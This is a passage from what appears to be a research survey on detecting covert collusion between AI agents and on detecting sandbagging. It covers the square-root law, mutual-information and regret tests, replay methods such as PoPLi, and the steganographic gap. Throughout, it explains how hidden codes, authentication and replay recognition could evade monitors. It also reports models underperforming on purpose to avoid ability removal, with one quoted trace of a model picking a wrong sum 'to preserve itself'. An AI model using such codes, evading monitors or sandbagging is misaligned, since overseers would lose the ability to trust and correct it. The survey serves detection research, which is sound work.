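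Pandey and colleagues prove that, when both values of the bit are equally likely and the code is balanced, the change in the distribution of messages is proportional to how much honest messages already depend on the bit. With up to 16 rejections, the change is practically equal to that dependence. From the honest messages alone, they calculated that the total variation distance in their test was 0.189, which limits any single-message monitor to an AUC of 0.671, close to the informed monitor's 0.645. If the honest sender had revealed nothing about the bit, the selecting sender would have been undetectable. Training agents to be more discreet therefore makes this kind of leak harder to find.

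Even the informed monitor lost its advantage against the balanced sender. Its AUC over 16 messages was 0.540, which is well within what guessing could produce with 64 groups of each kind. The sender's code revealed the bit in 97.7% of rounds, and 98.95% of routes were correct. Only the monitor with the true private bits could detect this sender.

In Denamganaï's simulated markets, reading more messages also did little to help monitors that had no information about what to look for. One language-model monitor read all of a seller's messages in each market and reported no collusion in any of the 50 markets, although 20 contained a covert code. Another read every seller's messages and reported collusion in nine of the ten markets that had none.

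### How evidence accumulates

Most colluders will not reproduce honest behaviour exactly. If each message is slightly unusual, the evidence grows with every message. Cachin shows that a warden who never makes a false accusation must miss at least a share 2^(−nD) of the colluders after n independent messages, where D is the relative entropy between honest and colluding messages. If D is 0.01 bits, the warden must miss at least 99.3% of colluders after one message, 50% after 100 and 0.1% after 1,000. If the warden accepts a small, fixed rate of false alarms, the share missed by the best test approaches this exponential decline.

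Colluders who hide information at a steady rate in this imperfect way will therefore be caught eventually. To stay hidden in a longer record, they have to hide less information in each message. Suppose half of ordinary messages end with "Thanks", while every message the colluders alter ends that way.

| Messages | Altered | Average surplus of "Thanks" | Typical chance variation |
|---|---|---|---|
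| 100 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 1,600 | 160 | 80 | 20 |
| 1,600 | 40 | 20 | 20 |

When the colluders alter 10 of 100 messages, the surplus is one standard deviation, no larger than ordinary chance variation. If they keep altering one message in ten, the surplus after 1,600 messages is four standard deviations, which an honest pair would almost never produce. To stay as inconspicuous as they were after 100 messages, they can alter only 40 of the 1,600, which is four times as many alterations in sixteen times as many messages.

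The amount that imperfect colluders can safely hide grows with the square root of the amount of material they hide it in, which is called the square-root law. *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (2021) gives the same relationship for hidden bits, so four times the material allows a message twice as long at the same risk of detection. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008) tested three ways of hiding data in digital images against four detection methods and found close agreement with the law. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* proved the law for material in which each element depends statistically on the one before, assuming the sender makes each change independently of the others.

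The law does not cover every colluder. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) advises taking it "with a pinch of salt", because in other models the hidden message can grow in direct proportion to the material. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) explains that the law need not apply to a sender that can rewrite the material it hides its message in. *Perfectly Secure Steganography* (Wang and Moulin, 2007) analyses methods of this kind, which keep the distribution exactly as it was. A language-model agent writes all its own text, so the law may not apply to it if it also has a shared key and access to its word probabilities. The law probably still applies to an agent that invents a simple code in conversation.

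Even a colluder bound by the law can do damage with very little information. For example, it needs less than two bits to tell two partners which of three bidders should win a contract.

### Actions that depend on each other

An overseer who does not know the code can look for dependence between the agents' actions. In *Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games*, Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava (2022) measure the mutual information between two players' actions, rather than between a secret and a message. They report that this detects varying levels of collusion in repeated Rock Paper Scissors and also works in poker, where players act in turn and cannot see each other's cards. The method doesn't require messages or a theory of how the players communicate.

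If two players choose rock, paper and scissors equally often and independently, their mutual information is 0. If they always match each other's choice, it is 1.58 bits. Mutual information falls quickly as the coordination weakens. If the players match half the time, instead of the third expected by chance, it is only 0.085 bits.

Weak dependence is hard to establish from short records, because chance matches make even independent players look slightly dependent. Over 30 rounds, an estimate calculated directly from the counts would average about 0.1 bits for two independent players, which is more than the true value for the pair that matches half the time. Over 3,000 rounds, that average falls to about 0.001 bits, and the pair's weak coordination is easy to detect.

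Some collusion produces no dependence for this method to find. If two sellers agree to charge £10 every day, the mutual information between their prices is 0, because a constant price carries no information about another price. With the one-time pad, the remark and the action are independent even though the action matches the secret every time. In the routing task, the balanced sender's messages and the receiver's decisions are related in the same way as those of honest agents.

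Honest agents' actions can also be correlated, which causes false alarms. For example, two sellers who read the same news about metal supplies will raise their prices on the same days. An overseer can avoid this by comparing only days with similar news, but has to know what news the agents saw. The problem is smaller in Rock Paper Scissors, because honest players have little reason to make correlated choices.

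### Outcomes that favour a few

Competition authorities already look for cartels by examining the outcomes of many transactions. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* describes how electricity regulators screen bids for unusually similar prices and for producers that hold back capacity together. In public procurement, researchers have trained classifiers on past cartel cases, using the spread of bids and the order in which firms win. A suspicious pattern leads to a closer audit before any fine.

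The order of winners can reveal a pattern that isn't visible in any single tender. If three equally matched firms bid in 12 independent tenders, the probability that they win in strict rotation by chance is about 1 in 89,000. Such a rotation still doesn't prove an agreement, because a firm that has just won a large contract may be too busy to bid low for the next one, which can produce the same pattern.

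For teams of AI agents with a shared goal, *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measures regret instead of prices. An agent's regret is how much more reward it could have earned by choosing its own best action, with everyone else's actions unchanged. The "coalition advantage" is the average regret of the agents outside a suspected group minus the average regret inside it. A positive value means that the group's members came closer, on average, to the best reward each could have earned than the other agents did. A positive value in a single run may be luck, so the researchers compare averages from repeated runs with and without a private channel.

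Researchers tested 19 models on cooperative tasks in which the best joint result was known. The agents assigned software work, scheduled meetings or transferred patients between hospitals. In one condition, two agents with ordinary instructions received a private channel. In another, the two also had instructions to maximise their own combined reward. A language model read the agents' messages and scored them for collusion from 0 to 5.

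| Change from the version without a private channel | Ordinary instructions | Instructions to favour the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |
| Message score rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |

Nakamura and colleagues interpret the first column as a sign that most models tend to collude when they get the chance, even if nobody tells them to. The count only weakly supports this. If the private channel made no difference, each model's advantage would be about as likely to rise as to fall, and 11 or more of the 19 would rise about a third of the time. 15 or more would rise only about 1% of the time. A private channel also gives the pair more chances to coordinate honestly, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot fully separate this from the effect of secrecy.

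Regret and messages can lead to different conclusions about whether agents colluded. Some agents used their messages to plan collusion but then often chose harmless actions, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". A regret test misses these attempts. Other agents gained an advantage while their messages looked innocent, so a message monitor would miss them. Across the 19 models, the two measures were only weakly negatively correlated.

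An overseer who watches only a team's performance can miss collusion, as the hospital task shows. Some groups had instructions to benefit themselves without lowering the overall result. When such a group included the agent that controls shared resources, the team's overall regret was between 0.04 and 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same as for honest teams. Groups with instructions to damage the result, even at their own expense, raised regret to between 0.16 and 0.3, high enough for such an overseer to have caught them.

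The coalition advantage can detect the careful group, but the overseer has to know which agents to test as a coalition. A team of ten contains 45 possible pairs. If the overseer tests each pair at a 5% false alarm rate, an honest team will produce more than two false alarms on average. The measure also requires an explicit goal and a way to divide the reward among the agents. A scheduling task has both, but drafting a contract may have neither.

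### Agents from different organisations

Companies that send agents to a shared marketplace cannot inspect each other's models, and may see only part of what the agents do. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, a detector proposal from August 2026, is for this setting. Steganalysis means detecting a hidden message from statistical traces without decoding it. The detector combines five signals:

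- mutual information, across runs, between what an agent writes and an outcome such as who wins a tender
- a test of whether the link between agents and outcomes is stronger than it would be if someone shuffled the agents' identities
- differences between the agents' wording and ordinary wording for the same task
- the timing and frequency of messages and actions
- the order and content of tool calls

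The alarm threshold is set using runs that the overseer knows to be honest, so that at most 1% or 0.1% of them trigger a false alarm. The planned tests cover procurement auctions, peer review and code review, with colluders that change their code whenever the detector learns to recognise it. Nobody knows yet how well the detector works, because the paper's results tables contain placeholders rather than measurements.

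The proposal's mathematical part does not depend on those results. It proves that the detection rate can exceed the false alarm rate by at most √(D/2), where D is the relative entropy between honest and colluding records, measured with natural logarithms. If D is 0.005, even the best possible detector flags at most five percentage points more of the colluding records than of the honest ones. If an overseer sees only a quarter of the colluders' messages, D is at most a quarter as large, which halves this limit.

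The paper also argues that detection is never better than chance below a certain rate of hidden communication. This holds for colluders who can reproduce honest behaviour exactly while sending information. For imperfect colluders, any such threshold depends on how long the overseer watches. If each of 100 independent decisions adds 0.005 to D, the total is 0.5 and the limit rises from five percentage points to 50. By the square-root law, a steady rate of communication that avoids detection over a week may not avoid it over a year.

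To use that longer record, an overseer has to know which sessions belong to the same agents. The paper warns that colluders can spread a message across several sessions, so that a detector that starts afresh each time never collects enough evidence. It suggests linking sessions through permanent agent identifiers, or adding up weak evidence across sessions. According to the paper, the hardest case will probably be agents that signal by choosing which true statements to make, because that leaves few traces in wording, timing or tool calls.

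## Re-running a system with one thing changed

An overseer who only watches the system can't choose which secret the sender receives. In the routing task, nobody could tell the balanced sender from the honest one without a trusted record of which private bit went with which message. An overseer who can re-run the system doesn't need that record, because they can set the bit themselves. They give the sender the same incident twice, with the same route but a different private bit, and check whether its messages change. This exposes the balanced sender, because its choice of phrase depends on the bit even though it uses every phrase as often as an honest sender would.

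### Noninterference as an experiment

To test for noninterference, the overseer repeats a logged run, changing only the secret. Computer scientists have long tested software this way. In *Testing Noninterference, Quickly* (2014), Hriţcu, Lampropoulos and colleagues ran randomly generated programs on designs for machines that are supposed to stop secrets from leaking. They found counterexamples for more than 45 bugs, so they avoided trying to prove that a broken design was secure.

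The overseer can change either the secret or the message that may carry it. In the earlier shared-key example, changing the secret and re-running both agents exposes the scheme. The overseer can also expose it by flipping agent A's remark in agent B's input and re-running only B with the same key. B's action then flips too, whereas an honest B with the same random draws would act as it did before.

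Changing the message is often easier, because it requires only the input that B received. But it shows only that B reacts to what A writes, as agents that work together are supposed to do. Changing the secret avoids this problem if the overseer can name a secret that should not matter, such as a patient's diagnosis in the routing task.

Chance makes both experiments harder to interpret. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) considers a security test run twice, changing only the hash seed, a technical setting with no bearing on the task. It defines "decision noninterference" as the requirement that changing such settings does not change the distribution of verdicts. Counting how often pairs of runs disagree can miss a violation. Suppose an attack succeeds in 50% of runs with one seed and 60% with another. Two runs with different seeds disagree half the time, but so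 do two runs with the first seed. An overseer therefore has to compare how often each outcome occurs under each condition, and needs repeated runs with nothing changed to know how much the outcomes vary by chance.

### A real second run and an imagined one

Re-running a system costs money and requires access, so it would be convenient if a capable monitor could predict the second run instead. Xu tested this on the shared assistant that sometimes states another customer's details, using the version in which a single trace contains no evidence of a leak. The second run repeats one customer's request with only the other customer's data changed. The answer changes if the assistant is leaking the other customer's address and stays the same if it is stating the first customer's own.

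Xu varied what the monitors knew and whether they received a rule for using that information. The rule was to block the session if the stated value differed between the two runs and approve it otherwise.

| What the monitor had | Balanced accuracy without the rule | Balanced accuracy with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| One trace | 50.5% | 50.4% (the monitor imagined the second run) |
| A real second run | 65.8% | 90.0% |
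| The customer's true value, from storage | 68.2% | 100% |

The first two rows are averages over nine models and the last over six. Imagining the second run did not help. The imagined value matched the real one only 1.2% of the time, compared with 25% for a random guess among the four possible values. In 62% of cases the models repeated the value they had already seen, and they then nearly always approved the session. When they imagined a different value, the rule told them to block, but they did so only 15% of the time. They had good reason not to act on a discrepancy they had made up. Better imagined runs would not have solved the problem, because an imagined run adds no evidence to the trace.

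A real second run gave the monitors the evidence, but they often failed to use it. One model scored 49% even when given the customer's true value. These were older models, and a current one might work out the comparison without a rule. With the rule and a real second run, individual models scored between 70% and 100%. The stored value gave the best results, but an overseer looking for collusion will rarely have its equivalent, because nobody records the price an honest agent would have set.

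Xu also repeated the experiment with a real software flaw. An inference server, which runs a language model for many users, had a fault in its cache that could give one user's stored data to another. Xu exploited the fault and changed only whose data was in the affected slot. Monitors scored 51.0% with one trace, 63.5% with a second run and 92.6% with a second run and the rule. With the second run and the rule, they scored 86.3% in agent sessions of 16 turns. As sessions grew from 2 to 64 turns, two of the seven models lost up to 39 points, while the other five stayed about the same or improved.

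The benefit of a second run varied more when Xu changed the kind of violation. One kind was sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. In this test, a user gives an opinion about a claim and the assistant judges whether the claim is true. Xu kept only the cases where the assistant agreed with the user, so a reader could not tell from one trace whether it was following the facts or the user. The second run reverses the user's opinion, which changes the verdict only if the assistant is sycophantic.

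| What the monitor had | Leak test | Sycophancy test |
|---|---|---|
| One trace | 50.5% | 49.6% |
| An imagined second run and the rule | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| A real second run | 65.8% | 80.6% |
| A real second run and the rule | 90.0% | 83.9% |
| Range between models for the row above | 70–100% | 50–100% |

With a second run and the rule, GPT-4o-mini scored above 95% on leaks but only 50% on sycophancy. An overseer who had tested a monitor only on leaks could therefore use it on sycophancy and get results no better than guessing. GPT-4o's score fell from 99% without the rule to 89% with it. When the relevant field is known in advance, a short program can make the comparison and avoid these errors.

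### Measuring whether an agent listens

Detecting collusion requires knowing whether one agent's message affected what another agent did. Researchers who train agents to communicate have studied this question for years. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) distinguish positive signalling from positive listening. An agent signals if its messages depend on what it sees or does, and listens if another agent's message changes its behaviour. In simple games, they found agents whose messages predicted their own next move but had no effect on the other player. A monitor that looked only for informative messages would have flagged these even though the other player wasn't using them.

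Their measure of listening is the causal influence of communication. *Emergent Language* (2024), a survey of the field, credits it to both Lowe and colleagues and Jaques and colleagues, who developed it independently. The researcher fixes a situation, puts each possible message into the listener's input in turn, and records how likely each action becomes. The influence is the mutual information between message and action, averaged over situations:

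CIC = average over situations of Σ p(m) p(a | m) log₂ [p(a | m) / p(a)]

Here p(m) is how often the speaker would send message m in that situation, and p(a | m) is how often the listener takes action a after receiving it. Suppose a seller sends "steady" and "soft" equally often. The influence is one bit if the listener always holds its price after "steady" and always cuts it after "soft", and zero if the listener ignores the messages.

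Measuring a message's effect separately in each situation matters because pooling the runs can hide the effect. When its stocks are low, a listener might hold its price after "steady" and cut it after "soft", then do the reverse when its stocks are high. If both situations are equally common, a count over all runs shows no connection between the message and the action. The causal influence is still one bit, because the message decides the action in every situation.

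This measure cannot detect collusion by itself, because it is also high for honest teamwork. A seller that reads "I am cutting my price tomorrow" has an obvious reason to react. The overseer needs to separate reactions to what a message means from reactions to a code hidden in it.

### Comparing the partner with an outsider

Denamganaï separates the two by rewording the message and by comparing the suspected partner with an agent that knows nothing of any code. Suppose that a message starting with S tells the partner to hold its price. "Steady demand this morning" contains the signal, but "Demand is steady this morning" does not, although any ordinary reader would take the same meaning from both. The test has five steps:

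1. Choose a turn in which the partner received the speaker's message before setting a price.
2. Have a language model reword the message without changing its meaning.
3. Copy the partner's logged prompt for the outsider, a fresh instance of the same model, and delete the partner's private instructions, memory and notes.
4. Run both agents several times with the original message and several times with the reworded one.
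5. Record whether each reply lowers, holds or raises the partner's previous price, or withdraws the offer.

Each agent's listening, PL, is the average total variation distance between its actions after the two versions of the message. The result, called Partner-Outsider Positive Listening or PoPLi, is the difference between the two agents:

PL(agent) = average over turns of TV[actions after original, actions after reworded]

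PoPLi = PL(partner) − PL(outsider)

With only five replies to each version, some differences will appear by chance, and they will be larger for an agent that behaves more randomly. Denamganaï therefore collects a second set of replies to the original message and subtracts the distance between that set and the first. In the invented example below, PoPLi is 0.6.

| | Partner | Outsider |
|---|---|---|
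| Replies to the original | hold 5 | raise 4, hold 1 |
| Second set, same message | hold 4, lower 1 | raise 5 |
| Replies to the reworded message | hold 1, lower 4 | raise 5 |
| Distance after rewording | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Distance with nothing changed | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Listening | 0.6 | 0.0 |

Denamganaï tested the method in a version of Agrawal and colleagues' auction, with three sellers and three buyers who traded for ten hours. All the agents ran on DeepSeek v4-flash. One seller sent short scripted remarks about the market, each written in two versions, one starting with S and the other with L. In markets with a code, its partner had instructions to hold its price after a message starting with S and lower it after one starting with L. Denamganaï ran ten markets of each of five kinds and replayed 40 turns for each row of this table.

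| Market | PoPLi | 95% interval | Markets flagged by a monitor that read every seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 | −0.09 to 0.04 | 9 of 10 |
| Joint reward, neutral messages | −0.01 | −0.13 to 0.10 | 10 of 10 |
| Joint reward, intention stated openly | −0.10 | −0.22 to 0.00 | 10 of 10 |
| Joint reward and code | 0.59 | 0.41 to 0.75 | 6 of 10 |
| Code and stated intention, hours when they agreed | 0.48 | 0.32 to 0.64 | 9 of 10 |
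| Code and stated intention, hours when they conflicted | 0.53 | 0.30 to 0.74 | (same ten markets) |

PoPLi was large wherever there was a code and close to zero elsewhere. In the first version of the experiment, rewording the coded messages changed the partner's actions by 0.615 and the outsider's by 0.000, so the gap came entirely from the partner. The outsider did not know the partner's last price in that version, but giving the outsider that price made little difference.

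The monitor that read every seller's messages flagged fewer markets with only a code than markets with no collusion. It flagged the other sellers' free discussion of minimum prices as collusion and never identified the two colluders. The monitor that read only the scripted seller's messages missed even openly announced pricing plans. It could not distinguish markets with a code from those with only a joint reward and neutral messages, because the script was the same in both.

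Several controls support the result. When Denamganaï replayed unedited prompts, the partner's most common reply matched its logged action in 84% of turns in the earlier markets and 92% in the later ones. The rewording changed the first letter in 236 of 240 messages. A model acting as judge found the meaning unchanged in 231 of them, but this check is weaker than it looks because the same model had done the rewording, and it had recognised only 81% of 16 pairs known to have the same meaning.

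A further control tested whether the outsider responded to messages at all, since an agent that ignores every message would also show no reaction to rewording. Denamganaï replaced the message with other remarks the speaker could have made at that point, because blank messages or remarks about a different hour's events might have changed the outsider's behaviour simply by being odd. When the speaker stated its intention openly, the message shifted the outsider's actions by 0.05, with an interval from 0.003 to 0.104. This suggests that the outsider was responding to the message, but only barely.

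The overseer in this experiment could also have found the code more easily by reading the partner's instructions, which explained it, or its notes, which mentioned it in all 40 of the coded turns first sampled. An overseer who has the full prompts would see these passages anyway, because they must be deleted to create the outsider. The test is therefore most useful for conventions that the logs do not state. Even then, a positive result shows only that two agents share a private channel. Two honest agents that have developed a shorthand over weeks of work might also react to a change in wording that an outsider would not notice.

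### What an informed reader can do with a message

A different approach is to measure how much a message helps a reader who knows the code compared with one who doesn't. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, call the difference the steganographic gap. The overseer picks a question with a known answer. A "receiver", which may know the code, and a "sentinel", a trusted model of similar ability that does not, each answer it with and without the message:

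usable information = best score with the message − best score without it

steganographic gap = receiver's usable information − sentinel's usable information

For example, suppose both readers are right 50% of the time without the message. With it, the receiver is right 90% of the time and the sentinel 60%. The receiver gains 40 points and the sentinel 10, so the gap is 30 points. Dividing by the receiver's gain gives a normalised gap of 0.75, meaning the sentinel cannot use three quarters of the message's useful content.

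This method doesn't require a sample of honest messages for comparison. It can also detect perfectly secure steganography if the hidden information helps with the chosen question.

In the experiments, the same model was both sender and receiver, and the messages were its own written reasoning. Anwar and colleagues first disguised more and more of the words in the version that the sentinel read, and the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 to 1. They then trained models to track a series of coin flips in codewords. One model wrote "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. Another could also write "East" for heads and "West" for tails.

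| Receiver | Sentinel | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|
| Four codewords | No codewords | 0.92 |
| Four codewords | Two codewords | 0.29 |
| Two codewords | No codewords | 0.70 |

The gap was close to zero when both readers were the same model. The sentinel was missing two codewords in both of the last two rows, but the gaps were very different. The size of the gap depends on how much the sentinel can work out, which the overseer has to measure. When sentinels had more room to reason about the two-codeword traces, they recovered the code more often and the gap shrank.

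In a third experiment, with a more realistic task, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in a cipher while it solved programming problems and planted a backdoor, a hidden fault triggered by a secret input. Both readers had to identify the secret input. The gap grew as the number of training examples rose from 2,000 to 6,000.

An overseer can miss hidden information by asking the readers the wrong question. Anwar and colleagues applied a cipher that changes letters but not digits to solutions of mathematics problems. Some of the solutions contained a remark about being in a test. When the readers had to give the answer to the problem, the gap was near zero, because the numbers were still legible. When they had to say whether the reasoning mentioned a test, the gap rose sharply.

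The result depends on the choice of sentinel as much as on the choice of question. A weak sentinel may fail to understand an ordinary message, which produces a gap even when the message contains no hidden code. Anwar and colleagues suggest repeating the measurement with several sentinels, because a gap that persists with very capable sentinels is better evidence of hidden content.

Some covert signals produce no gap because anyone can read them. In one experiment, a model summarised loan applications and then decided on them using only its summary. It had been trained to write negatively about English applicants and positively about Welsh ones. An untrained model that read the summaries predicted the correct decisions just as well, with 88% accuracy. The tone was therefore not steganography by this definition, but an overseer who wants to stop the discrimination would still need to notice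 it.

### Decoding a message and acting on it

The steganographic gap measures what a reader could learn from a message, and PoPLi measures what an agent does after receiving it. Going by these definitions, the two measures should give different results when agents can read a code but ignore it, or when they act on a signal that anyone could read. The table assumes that the overseer has asked a question that the hidden information helps to answer.

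| Case | Steganographic gap | PoPLi |
|---|---|---|
| The partner knows a code in the wording and acts on it | Positive | Positive |
| The partner knows the code but ignores it | Positive | About zero |
| Anyone could read the signal in the wording, but only the partner acts on it | About zero | Positive |
| The code lies in which facts the message mentions | Positive | About zero |

For detecting collusion, evidence that an agent acted on a message is usually more valuable than a steganographic gap. A gap doesn't show that the agent took part in anything, since an agent may be able to decode a message it never asked for. Denamganaï argues that PoPLi incriminates both agents because it shows that one used what the other sent. The steganographic gap is more suitable for a developer who wants to know whether a model's written reasoning can be trusted. In that case there is no second agent to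 catch, and the concern is that the model can read something in the text that the overseer can't.

The overseer can calculate the steganographic gap only if the receiver does its best on the question, and a receiver that knows about the test could deliberately do badly. PoPLi uses the agent's ordinary task, so there is no special question for the agent to fail on purpose. Both methods can miss an agent that stores the information and acts on it much later. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge this limit for the steganographic gap, and in Denamganaï's market the replay covers only the partner's next price.

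### Codes and collusion that replay can miss

**Codes carried by meaning.** If a seller mentions the weather to tell its partner to hold its price, rewording the message leaves the signal intact. Denamganaï proves that PoPLi is zero whenever both listeners react only to a message's meaning, whatever the colluders are doing. Replacing the remark with one on another topic would break the code, but honest agents might react to the new topic too. Changing the secret is a better test. If the seller then talks about transport costs instead of the weather, its choice of topic depended on the secret. The overseer has to re-run the sender and guess which secret the topic might reveal.

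An overseer who changes too little of a text may wrongly conclude that the agent isn't reading a hidden code in it. Rewording destroyed Denamganaï's code completely because the code was a single letter, but longer codes may survive small edits. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) edited texts that contained hidden messages and asked Gemini-3.5-Flash to decode them. In one example, they changed the first letter of a sentence so that the hidden word "me" became "ne", and the model still answered "me". Across 58 edits that each changed one hidden character, the model returned the original message 44 times and the edited message only four times. When they replaced the whole hidden message, the model returned the new one in 48 of 49 cases.

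Some systems let agents pass each other internal activations instead of text, so investigators can't reword the messages. *Beyond the Transcript* (Kaur, Chari and colleagues, 2026) compares the receiver's bids in an auction when such a message arrives, when a neutral one replaces it and when the system blocks it. In auctions between copies of the same model, this comparison alone had an average AUC of 0.81. Adding two checks for unusual activations raised the AUC to 0.99. The combined method reached 0.85 when the two agents ran on different models. These figures also count cases where the agents colluded in text.

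**Collusion through incentives.** PoPLi was about zero when two sellers shared a reward and sent neutral messages, because the messages did not cause their behaviour. An overseer could instead change the incentive by re-running the sellers, telling each to maximise only its own profits, and checking whether prices fall. Fish and colleagues did something similar when they replaced a pricing agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. This works only if the incentive is written in the prompt, not if training has made the agents inclined to keep prices high.

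**Conventions in shared weights.** Denamganaï's outsider is a copy of the partner's model. If the colluders rely on a convention that the model acquired in training, the outsider has it too and reacts the same way, so the gap shrinks. Models can coordinate through such conventions. In *For Your Eyes Only*, Shirnin and Kudelya (2026) had one copy of a model describe two words so that a separate copy could tell which was the target. The copies had no contact and no agreed code, and another model rejected descriptions with obvious signals. Gemini 3.1 Pro still succeeded with 92% of word pairs, compared with 25% for guessing. Models coordinated less well with models from other families.

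An outsider from another developer would be less likely to share such a convention, but it might also react differently to ordinary wording. Denamganaï suggests comparing several outsiders. If the gap grows when the outsider has different weights, the convention was probably in the weights. Anwar and colleagues saw a possible sign of this in their cipher experiment. They had trained GPT-4.1 to write the cipher, and the gap was smaller for sentinels based on GPT-4.1 than for those based on GPT-5.

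**Invented codes.** Denamganaï told the partner the code and scripted the messages, and Kaur and colleagues also supplied their code. These tests show that replay can expose a code that an agent follows reliably. Agents may follow a code they invented less consistently, which would make the difference harder to detect. There is some evidence that replay also works on invented codes. In *Despite Instructions*, Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of agents that developed a code through repeated interaction. When the researchers substituted a message written for a different secret, the receiver followed it in all 160 tested decisions. Without its history of earlier rounds, the receiver did little better than chance.

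That result also shows why the overseer must choose carefully what to delete from the outsider's prompt. If the prompt still includes the history that taught the partner the code, the outsider may learn the code too, and the gap will disappear.

None of the agents in these experiments were trying to evade replay. In *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, Schroeder de Witt (2026) points out that agents could authenticate their messages, for example with a secret mark that only the partner can check. An overseer could then no longer pose as a colluder or substitute a forged message. Denamganaï expects authentication to defeat the rewording test too, but this is less clear, because a partner that obeys the genuine message and ignores the altered one still acts differently in the two cases, which is what PoPLi measures. To evade the test, the partner would have to recognise that the overseer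 was replaying the genuine message too.

An agent that can recognise a replay could behave honestly until the test ends. Xu therefore cautions that a clean result applies to the runs the overseer carried out and does not guarantee how the system will behave at other times.

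## Sandbagging as a difference between runs

A model that recognises a test of its abilities can also sandbag, or do badly on purpose. Van der Weij and colleagues brought this problem into AI research with *AI Sandbagging* (2024). *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes one of their experiments, in which they told a model to give a wrong answer if the right one might provide dangerous information. The model then got questions wrong that it readily answered under other instructions.

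### What the test score leaves out

Let T be a model's score on a test, and C the score it would get if it were trying. The amount of sandbagging is C − T. The record of the test contains only T, so a reader can't calculate the amount of sandbagging from the record alone.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, trained a model called Cedar to answer as a much smaller model would unless its prompt contained a password. One question lists a clarinet, a couch, four chairs, five trombones and several other things, and asks how many are musical instruments. Cedar gives the correct answer, 11, when it has the password, and 8 when it doesn't. The small model, which isn't sandbagging, answers 6. Both wrong answers look like careless counting. If a model reproduced a weaker model's answers exactly, the total variation distance between the two would be zero, and no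 single-run monitor could tell them apart better than by guessing.

Repeated runs can separate sandbagging from most other causes of a wrong answer.

| Cause | What more runs would show |
|---|---|
| Inability | The model fails under all conditions |
| Random error | It sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails under the same conditions |
| Refusal | It openly declines, which is visible in one run |
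| Under-elicitation | It does better with a clearer prompt or an example |
| Sandbagging | It does better when it has no reason to do badly |

Random error makes small gaps unreliable. If a model gets 50 of 100 questions right in one condition and 55 of 100 different questions right in another, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time. Under-elicitation is harder to rule out. A model that fails because of a poor prompt also improves when the prompt changes, so the scores do not show why it did badly before.

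*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck et al., 2026) suggests two signs that a model has an ability it isn't using. Either the model succeeds on another prompt with nearly the same meaning, or a model with nearly the same weights succeeds on the original prompt. An overseer can therefore look for sandbagging by rewording the prompt or slightly changing the weights.

### Changing what the model knows about the test

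Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In *Finding Ceiling of Evaluation-Awareness* (originally titled *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness*), Chaudhary (2026) varied what models believed a test was for. Each model could open a file of questions and a file that explained the consequences of its score. According to the second file, the developers would remove the tested ability from the model after a low score in the control condition and after a high score in the second condition. In the third condition, another model rewrote the high-score threat over up to ten rounds to make it more persuasive.

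| Test and model | Control | Simple threat | Optimised threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, GPT-4o-mini | 97.8% | 97.8% | 4.0% |
| Arithmetic, Claude-3.5-Haiku | 99.8% | 99.7% | 26.5% |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.3-70B | 98.2% | 93.8% | 8.3% |
| Science questions, GPT-4o-mini | 81.8% | 78.8% | 68.2% |
| Programming, Claude-3.5-Haiku | 87.2% | 86.6% | 86.6% |
| Programming, Llama-3.3-70B | 86.6% | 86.0% | 0.0% |

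An overseer who tried only the simple threat would have found almost no sandbagging. These models are old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones, but the dependence on wording is a problem for any test that uses a single cue.

The reason for the gap is less clear. Chaudhary argues that the models were protecting themselves rather than following instructions, because the simple threat also named a score to stay under but had almost no effect. However, at least one of the optimised texts directly ordered the model not to exceed a certain score, so the models may have been obeying that order.

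Another version of this comparison changes only the style of the question. *Playing Dumb* compares models' answers to the same biosecurity questions, written once as exam questions and once as a casual user would ask them. When models had instructions to sandbag, their accuracy differed by more than 50% between the two styles. The comparison works only if the model does not recognise the casual version as a test.

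### When one run is enough

Chaudhary also examined 2,419 answers that were wrong under the optimised threat and right in the control condition. In one of them, the model added 385 and 898, got 1,283, wrote that it had to choose a wrong answer to preserve itself, and chose 1,265. A trace like this makes a second run unnecessary for comparison, because it records both the right answer and the decision not to give it.

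In 99.3% of the 2,419 cases, the reasoning revealed such a plan, and replacing that reasoning with the reasoning from the control run restored the right answer. The replacement is weak evidence about what caused the failure, because the control reasoning usually states the right answer. The plans revealed in the reasoning are more informative, and only three cases showed no sign of one.

Models sometimes state a plan to fail and then answer correctly. GPT-4o-mini did this on 78% of the science questions that it could answer in the control condition. A monitor that read only the reasoning would have counted all of these correct answers as underperformance.

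Finding no mention of sandbagging in a model's reasoning proves even less. Taylor and colleagues trained Cedar directly to underperform, so it didn't need to reason about doing so. Other models can hide their reasons. *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Li and Siegel in which models that knew their reasoning was monitored evaded the monitor 16% to 36% of the time. In *White Box Control at UK AISI*, a similar monitor seemed to do worse on harder tasks.

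Asking a model whether it is sandbagging is no substitute for comparing runs. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked ordinary models 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. Llama-3.3-70B falsely confessed in three answers and Llama-3.1-8B in six, while three other models made no false confessions.

### Reordering and rewording the questions

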